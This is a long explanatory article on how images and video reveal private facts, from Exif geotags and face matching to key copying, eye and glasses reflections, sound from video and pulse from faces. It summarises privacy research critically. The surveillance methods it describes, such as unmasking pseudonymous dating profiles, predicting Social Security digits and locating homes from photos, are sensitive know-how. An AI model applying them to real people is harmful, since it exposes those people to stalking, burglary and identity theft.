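# How Computer Vision Infers Private Facts from Ordinary Photographs and Videos

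## What a picture gives away and how inference is measured

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. For most of its history, its main task was recognition, which means naming what is visible in a picture, such as a face, an object or a line of text. The same methods now also support inference, which means concluding something that the picture does not show. Much of what people and companies infer from pictures concerns private attributes, facts about a person that they did not set out to disclose, such as their home area, health or marital status. Most of these pictures are ordinary ones that somebody shared for another reason.

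In an invented example, a woman bakes a birthday cake, photographs it on her kitchen counter, and posts the picture under a pseudonym to a baking forum to ask why the icing cracked. The cake has two candles, shaped like a 4 and a 0. Nobody is in the picture, but behind the cake there is a fridge with a school timetable on the door, a box of tablets, and a window with a church tower in the distance.

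### Three layers of one photograph

A camera stores metadata in the same file as the picture, mostly in a format called Exif (exchangeable image file format). Exif tags hold the camera's make and model, the exposure settings, the coordinates and the precise time of capture, according to *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025). Dublin Core, a metadata standards organisation, also lists altitude, direction and a small preview image. Apple's *Manage location metadata in Photos* explains that when an iPhone's camera has permission to use location services, the phone works out its position from GPS, mobile networks, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth and embeds the coordinates in every photo. People who receive the photo may be able to read them. If the baking forum passes on the file of the cake photo unchanged, the coordinates lead to the woman's kitchen without any computer vision. The industry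 bodies behind the format know of the problem. JEITA's *Exchangeable image file format for digital still cameras* (2024), the Japanese edition of the Exif standard, has an annex section on the possibility of inferring sensitive information about individuals.

Whether metadata survives posting depends on the site. For *Social Media Sites Photo Metadata Test Results 2019*, members of IPTC, a news-industry standards body, uploaded a file with known metadata to about a dozen services and checked whether the metadata remained. Unsplash and Pexels had stripped it, while Flickr offered the original file for download. Practices may well have changed since.

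Recognition identifies what is visible in the picture. A system can name the cake, the fridge and the tower, and read the candles, the timetable and the label on the tablets. Anyone can check these results by looking at the same picture.

Inference starts from the same objects and treats them as cues, visible details that make one conclusion more likely than another. The timetable suggests a child of school age. If the label on the tablets names a drug for high blood pressure, they suggest that somebody in the house has it. Each inference requires knowledge that isn't in the picture, such as what a drug treats or who pins timetables to fridges, and can be wrong even when every object is recognized correctly. The tablets may belong to the woman's father, who is visiting for the weekend, and somebody would have to ask her to find out because the picture can't show whose they are.

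Inference can also restore information that someone removed from the file. Google says on a help page that its photo service takes a picture's location from the camera when it can, and otherwise estimates it from landmarks and similarities to the user's other photos with known locations. Google also warns there that people who receive a picture without its location may still guess the place from a landmark.

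Weak cues can also identify a person when combined. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of pictures into four levels. The top level covers details that identify a person on their own, such as a recognisable face or a passport number. The second covers details that need a little linking, such as a full name or a medical condition. The third covers details that matter mainly in combination, such as age, occupation or hints of location, and the fourth covers mostly harmless context such as furniture. The paper cites a finding from database research that postal code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. The kitchen picture comes close to revealing all three. If the cake is for the woman and she posted the picture on her birthday, the candles give her birth year, the date of the post gives the day and month, and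 the tower narrows down the postal code.

### From pixels to an answer

To a computer, a colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A neural network turns those numbers into other numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and training adjusts the multipliers until the output comes out right on a large set of examples. In a classifier, the output is one score for each category on a fixed list, and the category with the highest score is the answer. Someone has to write the list and collect labelled pictures for each category. ImageNet, the best-known public collection, has 1.28 million training pictures for 1,000 categories. A classifier for marital status would need its own training and its own collection of kitchen pictures, each labelled with the owner's marital status.

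An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, computed by the same kind of network, which is trained to produce similar lists for similar images. The usual measure of similarity between two lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which equals 1 when they point the same way. A face search system computes an embedding for an unknown face, uses this measure to compare it with the embeddings of a gallery (the collection of named face images), and returns the nearest. Adding a person to the gallery takes one picture and no retraining.

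Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to language in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Their system, CLIP, has one network for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings in a shared space. They trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Each training step took N pictures with their N captions, raising the cosine for the N true pairs and lowering it for the N² − N false ones. Their batches of 32,768 pictures gave more than a billion false pairs per step. After training, CLIP can check a picture for a new category given only the category's name. For example, someone can embed the phrases "a kitchen in France" and "a kitchen in Norway" and see which is closer to the photograph's embedding. CLIP matched a standard earlier network on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's labelled pictures.

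A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers questions in words. It typically has three parts, which *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out: a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives worked numbers for Gemma 3, an open model from Google:

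- The model receives a picture of 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 4,096 patches.
- The vision encoder computes an embedding for each patch, and averaging over neighbours reduces these to 256 "visual tokens".
- The projector converts the tokens into the form in which the language model represents words.

The language model then processes the visual tokens together with the user's question and writes its answer piece by piece. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece given everything before it, which in a VLM includes the picture. A video is processed the same way, as a series of frames. In the Gemma example, each visual token represents an area of 56 by 56 pixels, so the model may be unable to read the timetable's small print even when it detects the timetable.

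This design explains why a VLM needs no training for each new attribute. The question specifies the attribute, and the language model has already learned from text how to link cues to conclusions. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4V identified the logo of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, in a dormitory room and inferred that the occupant probably lived in Wisconsin. It did not need training on dormitory rooms labelled by state. After testing more than 50 VLMs on 36 attributes, *MultiPriv* (2025) concluded that reasoning, more than perception alone, drives the privacy risk. That fits the design, but the benchmark was built to test how models link facts about a person, so it was perhaps likely to produce this result.

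The same knowledge includes stereotypes. If someone asks a VLM about the income of the woman who baked the cake, it can produce a fluent answer that reflects only what is common among people with such kitchens.

### Who does the inferring

How much the photograph reveals depends on who has it. Tsaprazlis and colleagues describe an observer by their outside information, their ability to draw inferences and their goal, which may be to identify a person or to learn something sensitive about them. Observers of the kitchen picture differ most in their outside information.

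A stranger has the posted picture, whatever metadata the forum left in the file, and a publicly available VLM. The company that runs a platform has more, because it received the original upload. Facebook and Instagram remove Exif data from uploaded photos but keep it in a separate database, according to *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024). The company also has the account's other pictures and contacts.

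An app with permission to read the phone's album may have thousands of pictures that the woman never posted. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Mickens, 2026) points out that users who grant this permission may think only of the photos, but the app also gains everything that can be inferred from them. Regulators have begun to act on album access. *Facebook may have access to your entire photo gallery* (Bradbury, November 2026) reported that Italy had fined Meta €805 million over Facebook's access to users' photos. Criminals can get similar material by breaking into cloud storage or through apps that read albums without authorisation, according to *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

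The police can start with the same material as the stranger. Where the law allows, they can also demand the original file from the platform, seize the phone, or search for a face in a gallery of official photographs. Their outside information includes records that the public cannot consult.

The person whom the inference concerns may have had no say in it. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. They distinguish the "data subject", whom the data is about, from the uploader. The subject may not know about the upload. In the kitchen, the child whose school timetable hangs on the fridge and the owner of the tablets are both in that position.

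### How studies score an inference

**Accuracy** is the share of answers that are correct, and it means little unless compared with the score from guessing. With four equally common answers, random guessing gets 25%. When some answers are more common than others, guessing the most common one scores higher. If 70% of the people in a test have a partner, a program that always answers "has a partner" scores 70% without analyzing the images. Some studies also compare models with people. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had 60 people infer the same attributes as the models from personal videos.

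Reported accuracy also depends on what counts as correct. Tömekçe and colleagues counted an age estimate as correct if its range overlapped the true range by more than half. For home location, GPT-4V scored 87.0% on their main count, which accepted the right country, but below 60% when they required the state or city wherever the label had one. People also disagree about the labels. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues asked annotators whether 22 attributes could be inferred from a set of pictures, they agreed 87.4% of the time overall, but only 80% of the time on details that matter mainly in combination, such as age and occupation.

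**Top-k accuracy** counts an answer as correct if the truth is among the system's k best guesses. It suits a face search that gives an investigator ten candidates. It also makes the system look more accurate than it is, since ten random picks from a gallery of 100 would include the right person 10% of the time.

In geolocation, the task of working out where a picture was taken, **distance error** is the distance in kilometres between the guessed place and the true one. Studies usually report the median error, or the share of guesses within some radius, because a few very large errors dominate the mean. If nine guesses land within 2 km and the tenth is 9,000 km off, the median is under 2 km and the mean is about 900 km.

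**AUC** (area under the curve) applies when a system gives each person a score for a trait. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the trait scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half. Suppose three people with the trait score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two people without it score 0.5 and 0.2. The person with the trait scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and scoring everyone with the trait above everyone without it gives 1.

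AUC does not depend on the **base rate**, the share of a population that has an attribute, but the chance that a positive result is correct depends on it heavily. When an attribute is rare, even a small error rate among the many people without it can produce more false positives than true ones. The section on reading traits from faces includes this calculation.

A **false match** occurs when a system matches images of two different people. The number of false matches grows with the size of the gallery. If a system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search for someone who is absent from a gallery of ten million faces will return ten false matches on average. The operator can reduce false matches by requiring a higher similarity for a match, but the system will then miss more true matches.

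**Abstention** is when a model answers "unknown" instead of guessing. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) separately measures coverage, the share of questions that the model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Accuracy on answered questions doesn't account for coverage. A model that answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 9 right scores 90%, while one that answers all 100 and gets 70 right scores only 70% but exposes 70 private facts instead of 9.

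Marking every abstention as an error creates a different distortion. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) observes that a guess can only help under this rule, so it rewards models for guessing. The rule also treats "unknown" the same as a safety refusal, which reflects a developer's policy rather than the evidence in the picture. When Tömekçe and colleagues asked GPT-4V plainly for private attributes, it refused 54.5% of the time and answered 20.6% of all questions correctly, or about 45% of those it did not refuse.

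A model's answer of "unknown" does not reliably identify pictures that lack evidence. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested VLMs on spatial questions, some of them unanswerable because one object hid another. It measured the share of a model's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions and the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. No model scored above 55% on both measures.

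## Geotags, name tags and early face matching, to 2013

The woman who posted her cake to the baking forum used a pseudonym and left herself out of the picture. Around 2010, the common view was that a picture without a name was safe, because somebody would have to recognize the person or place by eye, and nobody had time to look through millions of pictures. So members of dating sites who wanted privacy posted clear photos of their faces under made-up names, and sellers on Craigslist, a US classified ads site, hid their email addresses but showed photos of their own garages.

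Specialists had similar expectations. Stone, Zickler and Darrell wrote in *Autotagging Facebook* (2008) that it was difficult to imagine matching a face against all of Facebook, which then had about 70 million active users. These expectations first proved wrong for places, and computer vision had almost nothing to do with it.

### Coordinates in the file

Exif began as a Japanese industry format for details such as exposure time and later gained fields for latitude and longitude, which smartphones began to fill automatically. In 2010, Friedland and Sommer's *Cybercasing the Joint* described how the iPhone 3G wrote coordinates into every photo and video it took unless the owner switched this off in the general settings. On Android phones, the owner had to switch it on. Even indoors, the iPhone's coordinates were often precise enough to identify a postal address.

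Such coordinates are called geotags, and a casual viewer doesn't see them. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought few people knew about them, according to IAPP (2010), an association of privacy professionals.

Friedland and Sommer counted geotags on three sites. The same summer, the security researcher Ben Jackson looked for geotags in photos people had linked to on Twitter and similar services, according to *Why location privacy matters* (2010).

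| Where | Material | Share with coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr, January to April 2010 | 158 million photos | 4.3% |
| YouTube | estimate from search results | about 3% |
| Twitter and photo services | 2.5 million links | 2.6% |
| Craigslist, San Francisco Bay Area, four days | 68,729 photos | 1.3% |

Although these shares are small, they represented many photos. In their slides, Friedland and Sommer put the number of geotagged photos on Flickr at 180 million. Flickr's geotagged share had fallen from a peak of 9.3% in late 2006. They suspected that it fell because Flickr imported coordinates only for users who asked for it, and most newer users didn't.

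They then searched Craigslist as a burglar might, and found cars in private parking spaces and diamonds that the sellers had evidently photographed at home. They could usually confirm the location by comparing the photo with Google Street View. Some sellers noted when to call, which hints at when the house is empty. Many of the sellers had chosen the anonymous email option and given no address or phone number, so they probably didn't know that their photos contained coordinates. To test how precise the coordinates were, Friedland and Sommer photographed a bicycle in front of a garage with an iPhone 3G. The coordinates were accurate to within about a metre.

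On Twitter they followed a reality-TV host. The service that stored his photos kept their Exif data, which led them to his studio, his home and the places where he walked his dog. On YouTube they searched for families on holiday. A short program collected about 1,000 videos from around Berkeley, California, that matched the word "kids", and then some 50,000 videos from the same accounts. Of these, 106 came from more than 1,000 miles away and had gone online that week. About a dozen had titles that looked promising. The researchers examined one closely and found a father who was then in the Caribbean and whose other videos showed his children at home near Berkeley.

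These results are weak evidence of harm. Friedland and Sommer did not check the Craigslist addresses, the holiday case involved only one family, and the indoor coordinates were too imprecise to identify that family's house. The results are much stronger evidence that such searches take little effort. Each YouTube search took about 15 minutes, most of the filtering was automatic, and nobody had to recognize anything until the last step.

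### Friends who never appear together

In a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2010, David Crandall, Jon Kleinberg, Dan Huttenlocher and colleagues tested whether geotags, which show where photos were taken, can also reveal who knows whom. They used 38 million Flickr photos from about half a million people. Each photo had a time and a location, which either the camera had recorded or the user had marked on a map. According to Knight's *Online photo coincidences betray your friends*, they divided the Earth into cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude, roughly 80 km across at middle latitudes. For every pair of users, they counted the cells in which both had taken a photo on the same day, then checked whether the two were contacts on Flickr.

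Of all pairs, 0.0134% were contacts, or about one in 7,500. The share was 5% among pairs with three coincidences and nearly 60% among pairs with five. Coincidences in smaller cells and shorter time spans made it more likely that a pair were contacts.

A simple model by the same researchers helps explain why the probability of friendship climbs so steeply. Suppose that 7,500 people have exactly one friend each, and that there are 100 places to go. Each day, a pair of friends has a 5% chance of going somewhere together, and otherwise each person picks a place at random. Two strangers pick the same place on 1% of days, while two friends end up in the same place on 0.05 + 0.95/100 = 5.95% of days. A coincidence is therefore about six times as likely between friends, so by Bayes' rule each one multiplies the odds of friendship by about six. The odds start at 1 to 7,498. Three coincidences multiply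 them by 5.95³ ≈ 211, which gives a probability of about 3%, and five multiply them by 5.95⁵ ≈ 7,457, which gives about 50%. The calculation ignores the days when the two were apart, each of which lowers the odds by about 5%, and real people have more than one friend, but the results are fairly close to the measured figures.

Coincidences could also have led to the contacts, since people may seek out others who photographed the same sights. *Not-so-confidential confidantes* (2010), a Cornell University press release, explains that to rule this out, the team compared photos from after a certain date only with contacts from before it. The team also controlled for friends who upload the same photos and for the possibility that sociable users geotag more. Crandall told Knight that the percentages are probably too low, because many users hide their contacts or don't list any. They could also be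 too high, since people may take more photos when they are out with friends.

The press release overstates the data in saying that three coincidences predict a tie "with high probability", since 95 of 100 pairs with three coincidences had no visible link. The percentages also don't measure how many friendships such a search would find, because they cover only the pairs that had enough coincidences.

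Even so, the finding weakens the case for making geotags less precise. Friedland and Sommer had proposed a slider that would let phone owners choose how precise their geotags should be, and the phone would drop the last digits of the coordinates to match. Kleinberg also suggested blurring times and places. But Crandall's main figures came from cells 80 km wide, so blurring strong enough to hide a house would leave those coincidences almost untouched. The photos themselves may show only landmarks and no people.

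### Name tags as training data

Identifying faces, unlike reading geotags, required a gallery of named faces for comparison. Building one by hand would have been expensive, but Facebook's users did it for free by marking faces in photos and attaching names to them. Stone and colleagues pointed out that users had an incentive to do this because Facebook announced each newly tagged photo to the friends of the people in it, which made tagging a way of sharing.

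In their study, just 53 volunteers gave access to their own photos and those in which their friends were tagged. This produced 1.28 million tagged photos, from which software extracted 438,489 named faces. The volunteers and their friends numbered 15,752 people, most of whom had not volunteered. About 74% of these people were tagged in at least one photo, and software could detect at least one frontal face for nearly all of those tagged.

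The tags also made recognition easier by narrowing the search. Well over 99% of the people tagged in the volunteers' albums were Facebook friends of the photographer, so the software had to choose among several hundred faces instead of millions. Stone and colleagues substantially improved accuracy by combining the face scores with data on who was friends with whom and who often appeared together.

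Facebook soon turned the same idea into a product. In December 2010, the Associated Press (2010) reported that the site would begin suggesting names by comparing new photos with ones in which people were already tagged. Users were adding over 100 million tags a day. Anyone who didn't want their name suggested had to turn the feature off.

### From a face to a name, and from a name to a number

Face recognition had improved quickly. In US government tests, the best system of 1997 missed 54% of true matches at a setting that let through one false match in 1,000 comparisons. By 2010 the best system missed 0.3%. Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman (2014), in *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality*, cite these figures as background to three experiments they first presented in 2011. The experiments tested what an outsider could do with public photos and PittPatt, a face recognizer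 that anyone could buy at the time.

**Dating profiles.** For the first experiment, the researchers collected 277,978 Facebook profiles of people who probably lived in one North American city, using only a search engine and never logging in to Facebook. PittPatt found 110,984 faces in the main profile photos, and these became the gallery. The unknown faces came from a popular dating site, where 5,818 members from the same city used pseudonyms. PittPatt detected a face in 4,959 of their profiles and picked the most similar Facebook face for each.

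Even at one false match per 1,000 comparisons, each search of such a gallery would return about 111 strangers. The software's choice could not count as proof, so at least five people graded each pair of photos. Two-thirds or more of the graders saw a definite or likely match for 369 of the 5,818 members (6.3%). A simple majority did so for 610 (10.5%), which is the source of the often-repeated "one in ten".

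Nobody knows how many of these matches were right, because the dating site's members had hidden their identities and the researchers had no list of true names. Lookalikes may have fooled the graders, whose agreement was only moderate (0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The figure may also be too low, because some members had no Facebook profile, and the researchers used only one Facebook photo per person and ignored the second- and third-best candidates.

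The labour of comparing faces by hand had protected the pseudonyms. The computer made more than 500 million comparisons in about 15 hours on four rented processor cores. The human graders took 14 seconds per pair, so one person would have needed almost two million hours to do the same work.

**Students on a campus.** In the second experiment, the researchers stopped passers-by in a college building and took three webcam photos of each. While the 93 participants filled in a survey, a server compared their faces with 353,234 faces from profiles in the college's Facebook network. Each search took about three seconds and returned the ten best candidates. In 31.18% of cases, all three graders found the participant among the ten. Participants who looked through candidates from a smaller gallery recognized themselves at about the same rate, 33.3%, which makes this result more solid than that of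 the first experiment.

The score counts a match if the right face was among the top 10 candidates, so somebody still had to pick it from the list. On the other hand, some participants were not in the college network, so the best possible result was about 89%. Almost half of the participants wrongly believed that strangers couldn't see their main profile photo. One had said beforehand that his privacy settings would keep him from being found, but PittPatt found him in a photo a friend had uploaded.

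**Further personal data.** Seven months later, the researchers invited 29 of the people they had identified to a second survey, and 18 took part. The researchers had listed five interests from each person's Facebook profile, and on average 3.72 of them were correct. Once the face had led to the profile, finding these interests was mostly a matter of looking them up. The researchers also tried to infer part of each participant's Social Security number, the nine-digit number Americans use to prove who they are to banks and employers. They took birth dates and home towns from the profiles and used their earlier algorithm, built on public records of dead people, to predict the first five digits. The prediction was correct within two attempts for 16.67% of the participants and within four for 27.78%. Random guessing would succeed within two attempts in 0.0028% of cases.

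These percentages correspond to three and five people, and apply only to people whom the software had already recognized. If the 18 were typical, going from an unknown face to five correct digits would work for about 9% of the people who walked past (0.31 × 0.28). That is still a high rate for a criminal who can easily repeat the process. A false match at the start would also carry through to later steps, attaching a stranger's birth date to the face.

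### Limits that were supposed to disappear

The researchers did not think that their method would work on the whole country yet. Acquisti (2012), in *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, named four obstacles and called them "transient, not systemic":

- Comparing one face with 280 million Americans would take over four hours on the hardware they had used. He expected computing to become cheaper.
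- A gallery of millions contains many lookalikes, and therefore many false matches. He expected error rates to keep halving about every two years.
- Poor light, facial hair and turned heads confused the software. Other researchers were working on this.
- Many people had no suitable photo online. Social networks were filling that gap.

The first forecast soon held up. By 2014, Acquisti and colleagues estimated that the 15-hour job would take less than 30 minutes on the largest machine that Amazon rented out. The second forecast was bolder than it sounds, because a gallery of 280 million is about 800 times the size of the campus gallery. If false matches had merely halved every two years, the number per search would have taken about 19 years to fall back to the campus gallery's level. Deep neural networks changed that pace from 2014.

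### What the platforms changed

Some sites were already removing metadata without being asked. Friedland and Sommer noticed that Craigslist deleted the Exif data when it re-encoded photos that sellers uploaded directly, and that the software of many large sites dropped it by accident. The leaks came from photos that sellers had linked from elsewhere, from personal blogs and from services such as TwitPic. Facebook, Instagram and other sites later removed metadata routinely.

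Removing the metadata makes it much harder for a stranger to repeat the Craigslist search. It offers less protection from Facebook and Instagram themselves, which keep the data they remove and could still count coincidences as Crandall did. Users also still add place names to their posts by hand, and later models can work out the location from the church tower in the picture without any metadata.

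Companies mostly limited face recognition in their own products. Facebook let users opt out of name suggestions, and in 2013 Google banned face recognition apps from Glass, its camera-equipped spectacles. Neither measure affected the data that the dating experiment had used. Facebook still required real names and made every main profile photo public, which was all an outsider with a face recognizer needed to match faces to names.

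## Keys, reflections, sound and pulse recovered from images, from 2008

The searches for geotags and faces relied on coordinates and name tags that phones and users had attached to pictures. Other researchers looked for facts in the pixels themselves, using details too small or too quick for anyone to notice. How much they could recover depended mainly on how many pixels a detail covered and how many frames the camera took per second. Software can sharpen an edge or combine several frames, but it can only guess at a detail that left no trace in the file.

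### Copying a key from a photograph

The depths of the cuts along a house key's blade determine which locks it opens. Manufacturers use only a few standard depths, so a short numeric code describes the whole key. In *Reconsidering Physical Key Secrecy* (2008), Laxton, Wang and Savage read this code from photographs. Their software corrected the picture for the viewing angle, measured each cut with some help from the user, and chose the nearest standard depth. Neighbouring depths can differ by as little as 0.3 mm.

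With a 2-megapixel phone about 15 cm from the key, the software's first guess was right for eight of ten keys of one common US brand and four of ten of another, whose cut depths are closer together. It found the right code for all 20 within four guesses. The researchers also attached a camera to a small telescope, at a total cost of less than $2,000. From 100 feet (30 metres) away, they got seven of ten keys right on the first guess and all ten within three. From a roof 195 feet away, they tried two keys and could read only one, after sorting through about 40 photos, many blurred by wind.

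These were test keys, but people had already copied real ones from pictures. Laxton and colleagues cite Ross Kinard, who used a public photo to copy the key that secures the printer in a Diebold voting machine, and a locksmith who advertised copies made from emailed photos. They also found several hundred pictures on Flickr that looked sharp enough to copy keys from. They didn't copy any of these keys because they saw no ethical way to check the results.

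Suppose a house key hangs on a hook in the kitchen picture, facing the camera from one metre away. The main camera of an iPhone 16 Pro takes pictures 8,064 pixels wide, according to *EyeQ* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026). With its wide-angle lens, a detail of size s at distance d covers about 5,600 × s/d pixels. A 0.3 mm step between two cut depths on the key therefore covers 5,600 × 0.3/1,000 ≈ 1.7 pixels. That is marginal even at one metre, since the telescope provided about 9 pixels per step at 100 feet.

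If the baking forum shrinks the picture to 1,080 pixels wide, every length shrinks by a factor of 7.5, and the step covers about 0.2 pixels. A row of cuts 15 mm long still covers 11 pixels, so a VLM may recognize that a key is hanging there, but the depths of the cuts are lost. The cut-off isn't exact, because software can locate a sharp edge to within a fraction of a pixel, though blur and compression soon remove that advantage. Some VLMs now zoom in on parts of a picture automatically, but this only enlarges the pixels left in the file.

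### Reflections in eyes and glasses

The cornea, the clear front of the eye, acts as a small curved mirror that reflects a wide view of the surroundings. For *Identifiable Images of Bystanders Extracted from Corneal Reflections*, Jenkins and Kerr (2013) photographed eight volunteers from a metre away with a 39-megapixel camera while bystanders stood nearby, each lit by their own lamp. A bystander's face reflected in a volunteer's eye covered 322 pixels on average, compared with about 12 million for the volunteer's own face.

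Students compared each enlarged reflection with a good photo of either the same person or a lookalike. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Students who didn't know the bystanders were right 71% of the time, and classmates who knew them were right 84% of the time. In another test, nine out of ten people who knew Jenkins named him from a reflection without a photo for comparison. Familiarity with the face made up for some of the missing detail.

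The result depends on the full-size file. The photos were 5,412 pixels wide, and shrinking them to a width of 1,080 would reduce the reflected face from 322 pixels in total to about 13. Jenkins and Kerr cite earlier research showing that people can recognize familiar faces in images as small as 7 by 10 pixels, or 70 in total. The method also needs good light and a sharp, roughly frontal view of the eyes.

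Jenkins and Kerr expected phones to reach 39 megapixels soon, and some now have. Lee and colleagues used an iPhone's 48-megapixel rear camera to photograph the eyes of ten people in an office, in a kitchen and on a campus, then asked VLMs to describe the surroundings from the reflections. At 20 to 40 cm, the image of the eye was typically 150 to 300 pixels wide, similar to the eye images Jenkins and Kerr took from a metre away with a better lens. The phone's 12-megapixel front camera, which people normally use for selfies, was not good enough for this.

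Some of the headline results are weaker than they look. The model that found the most objects, Gemini 3 Flash, told indoor from outdoor scenes in 96.4% of 140 trials, but 130 of these trials were indoors, so always answering "indoor" would have scored 92.9%. The model detected the monitor in 87.5% of office trials, but it also reported one in 86% of kitchen trials, where there was none, so its reports were almost no evidence that a monitor was present. The false reports usually came from misreading a bright window or an open fridge.

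When the prompt mentioned that the user was in a kitchen, the average number of wrong objects fell from 3.7 to 1.0, and the number of correct ones rose from 1.4 to 2.5 out of 12. Some of that gain may come from guesses based on what kitchens usually contain. Still, in the best office trial, another Gemini model named seven of the 12 objects, including a picture of a cat on the screen, and listed no wrong ones.

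Glasses are larger and flatter mirrors than eyes, and on a video call they can reflect the wearer's screen back to the webcam. In 2022, Long, Yan and colleagues, in *Private Eye*, derived the height in pixels of a reflected letter:

p = h · g / (d² + 2dg) · k · N

Here h is the height of the letter on the screen, d is the distance from the screen to the glasses, and g is the focal length of the outer surface of the lens, which is longer for flatter lenses. N is the number of pixel rows in the video, and k is a constant of the camera, about 1.1 to 1.4 for laptops. For a letter 20 mm tall, 30 cm from the glasses, the formula predicts 9 to 12 pixels on a webcam with 720 rows, and the researchers measured 10.

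Researchers then tested whether single capital letters could be read from their reflection in a Zoom caller's glasses. The caller sat 40 cm from a bright screen in favourable room light. Software merged eight video frames into one clearer image, and online workers tried to read it. With one pair of prescription glasses, the workers recognized more than 75% of letters that were 10 mm tall on the screen. Automatic text recognition did considerably worse. Text of that size is rare outside headlines, as Tech.co noted in *No, Your Glasses Reflection Won’t Reveal (Much) Data Over Zoom*.

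Compression also made letters hard to recognize when the wearer's upload speed fell below 1 megabit per second, and almost unreadable below half that speed. Whole pages are easier to tell apart than letters. In a test with ten participants, the researchers identified which of 100 popular websites was on the screen with up to 94% accuracy. They predicted that 4K webcams, which have three times as many rows of pixels, would expose most header text on popular sites.

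Even a bare face reflects some light from the screen. In *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this light to infer which of 28 applications a person had open during a video call. In their measurements, a colour pattern had to fill at least a sixteenth of the screen to make a detectable difference, which is far too coarse for reading text but can be enough to distinguish the layouts of two programs. In tests with 24 students at ordinary call quality (360 to 720 rows of pixels), the system was right 99.32% of the time.

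Much of that accuracy comes from a correction that assumes people stay in one application for a while. Without it, accuracy within each type of application was 84% to 92%. The students used each application for a full minute, which fits that assumption better than real multitasking does. Accuracy fell to 15% when a second screen lit the face, to 18% with Zoom's skin-smoothing filter and to 14% outdoors.

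### Sound from silent video

Sound makes the surfaces of objects vibrate slightly. In *The Visual Microphone*, Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014) measured these vibrations in silent video and turned them back into sound. Each frame records the surface's position once, and capturing a tone takes at least two frames per vibration, so video at 30 frames per second can capture frequencies only up to 15 Hz, which is below the range of human hearing.

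The researchers instead used high-speed cameras to recover a tune from a bag of crisps at 2,200 frames per second, and speech at 20,000 frames per second from a patch of the bag only 192 pixels wide. The recovered speech was comparable to that from a laser instrument, according to Laser Focus World's *Ambient speech is recovered from video of a bag of chips*. Processing a video took two to three hours, according to The Register's *BAD VIBES* (2014), and one clip on a data page from MIT CSAIL, the researchers' laboratory, is 13.3 GB.

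Many ordinary cameras can partly overcome the frame-rate limit because they read the sensor one row at a time, a design known as a rolling shutter. Each row records a slightly later moment than the one above it. A camera with 720 rows filming at 60 frames per second records 43,200 rows per second, though with gaps between frames. Davis and colleagues used this to recover a tune from consumer-camera video of a chocolate wrapper.

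That camera exposed each row for only 1/2,000 of a second, which requires plenty of light. Longer exposures blur fast vibrations together. The method would probably also fail on ordinary uploads, because resizing merges neighbouring rows and compression discards tiny differences between frames. Most uploaded videos have a soundtrack, so the method would matter mainly for footage whose owner had removed the sound.

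### Measuring a pulse from a face

A pulse is slow enough for any video camera. A heart that beats 72 times a minute has a frequency of 1.2 Hz, far below the 15 Hz limit of ordinary video, but the change it causes in the picture is very small. Verkruysse and colleagues first proposed measuring the pulse from the colour of the face in 2008, according to *Mobile Imaging Solutions for Medical Diagnosis* (2026). The method is called remote photoplethysmography, and its classical form, which Mishra (2026), in *SAMA*, builds on, works like this:

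1. Each heartbeat sends blood into the skin of the face. Blood absorbs light, so the colour of the skin changes slightly.
2. The software finds the skin in each frame and averages its red, green and blue values. Random noise mostly cancels out: averaging 10,000 pixels with independent noise reduces it by a factor of 100.
3. It combines the three colours in a way that suppresses changes in overall brightness, such as those from a moving head.
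4. It filters out everything except frequencies between 0.7 and 3 Hz, or 42 to 180 beats per minute.
5. It calculates the strength of each remaining frequency and takes the highest peak as the pulse. A peak at 1.2 Hz means 72 beats per minute.

The last step can go wrong when something else in the video repeats at a similar rate. If a person nods 90 times a minute, the highest peak may be at 1.5 Hz. Mishra's software reduces such errors by giving less weight to frequencies that also appear in the motion or the background, and by assuming that the heart rate changes gradually.

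Under good conditions, heart rate can be measured very accurately from facial video. *Facial video photoplethysmography for measuring average and quasi-instantaneous heart rate* (2025) tested mostly young, white people who were sitting at rest. All the 60-second measurements were accurate to within one beat per minute, as were 94.5% of the four-second measurements.

Mishra tested one method with the same settings on five public collections of videos. Over ten-second stretches, the average error in pulse rate was about one beat per minute in two collections of webcam and machine-vision footage, and three in a collection of people recovering from exercise. It rose to nine in handheld phone clips of heart patients and to eleven in phone videos of two people in varied light and motion. Leaving out the 20% of readings with the lowest confidence cut the overall error from 4.1 to 2.3 beats per minute.

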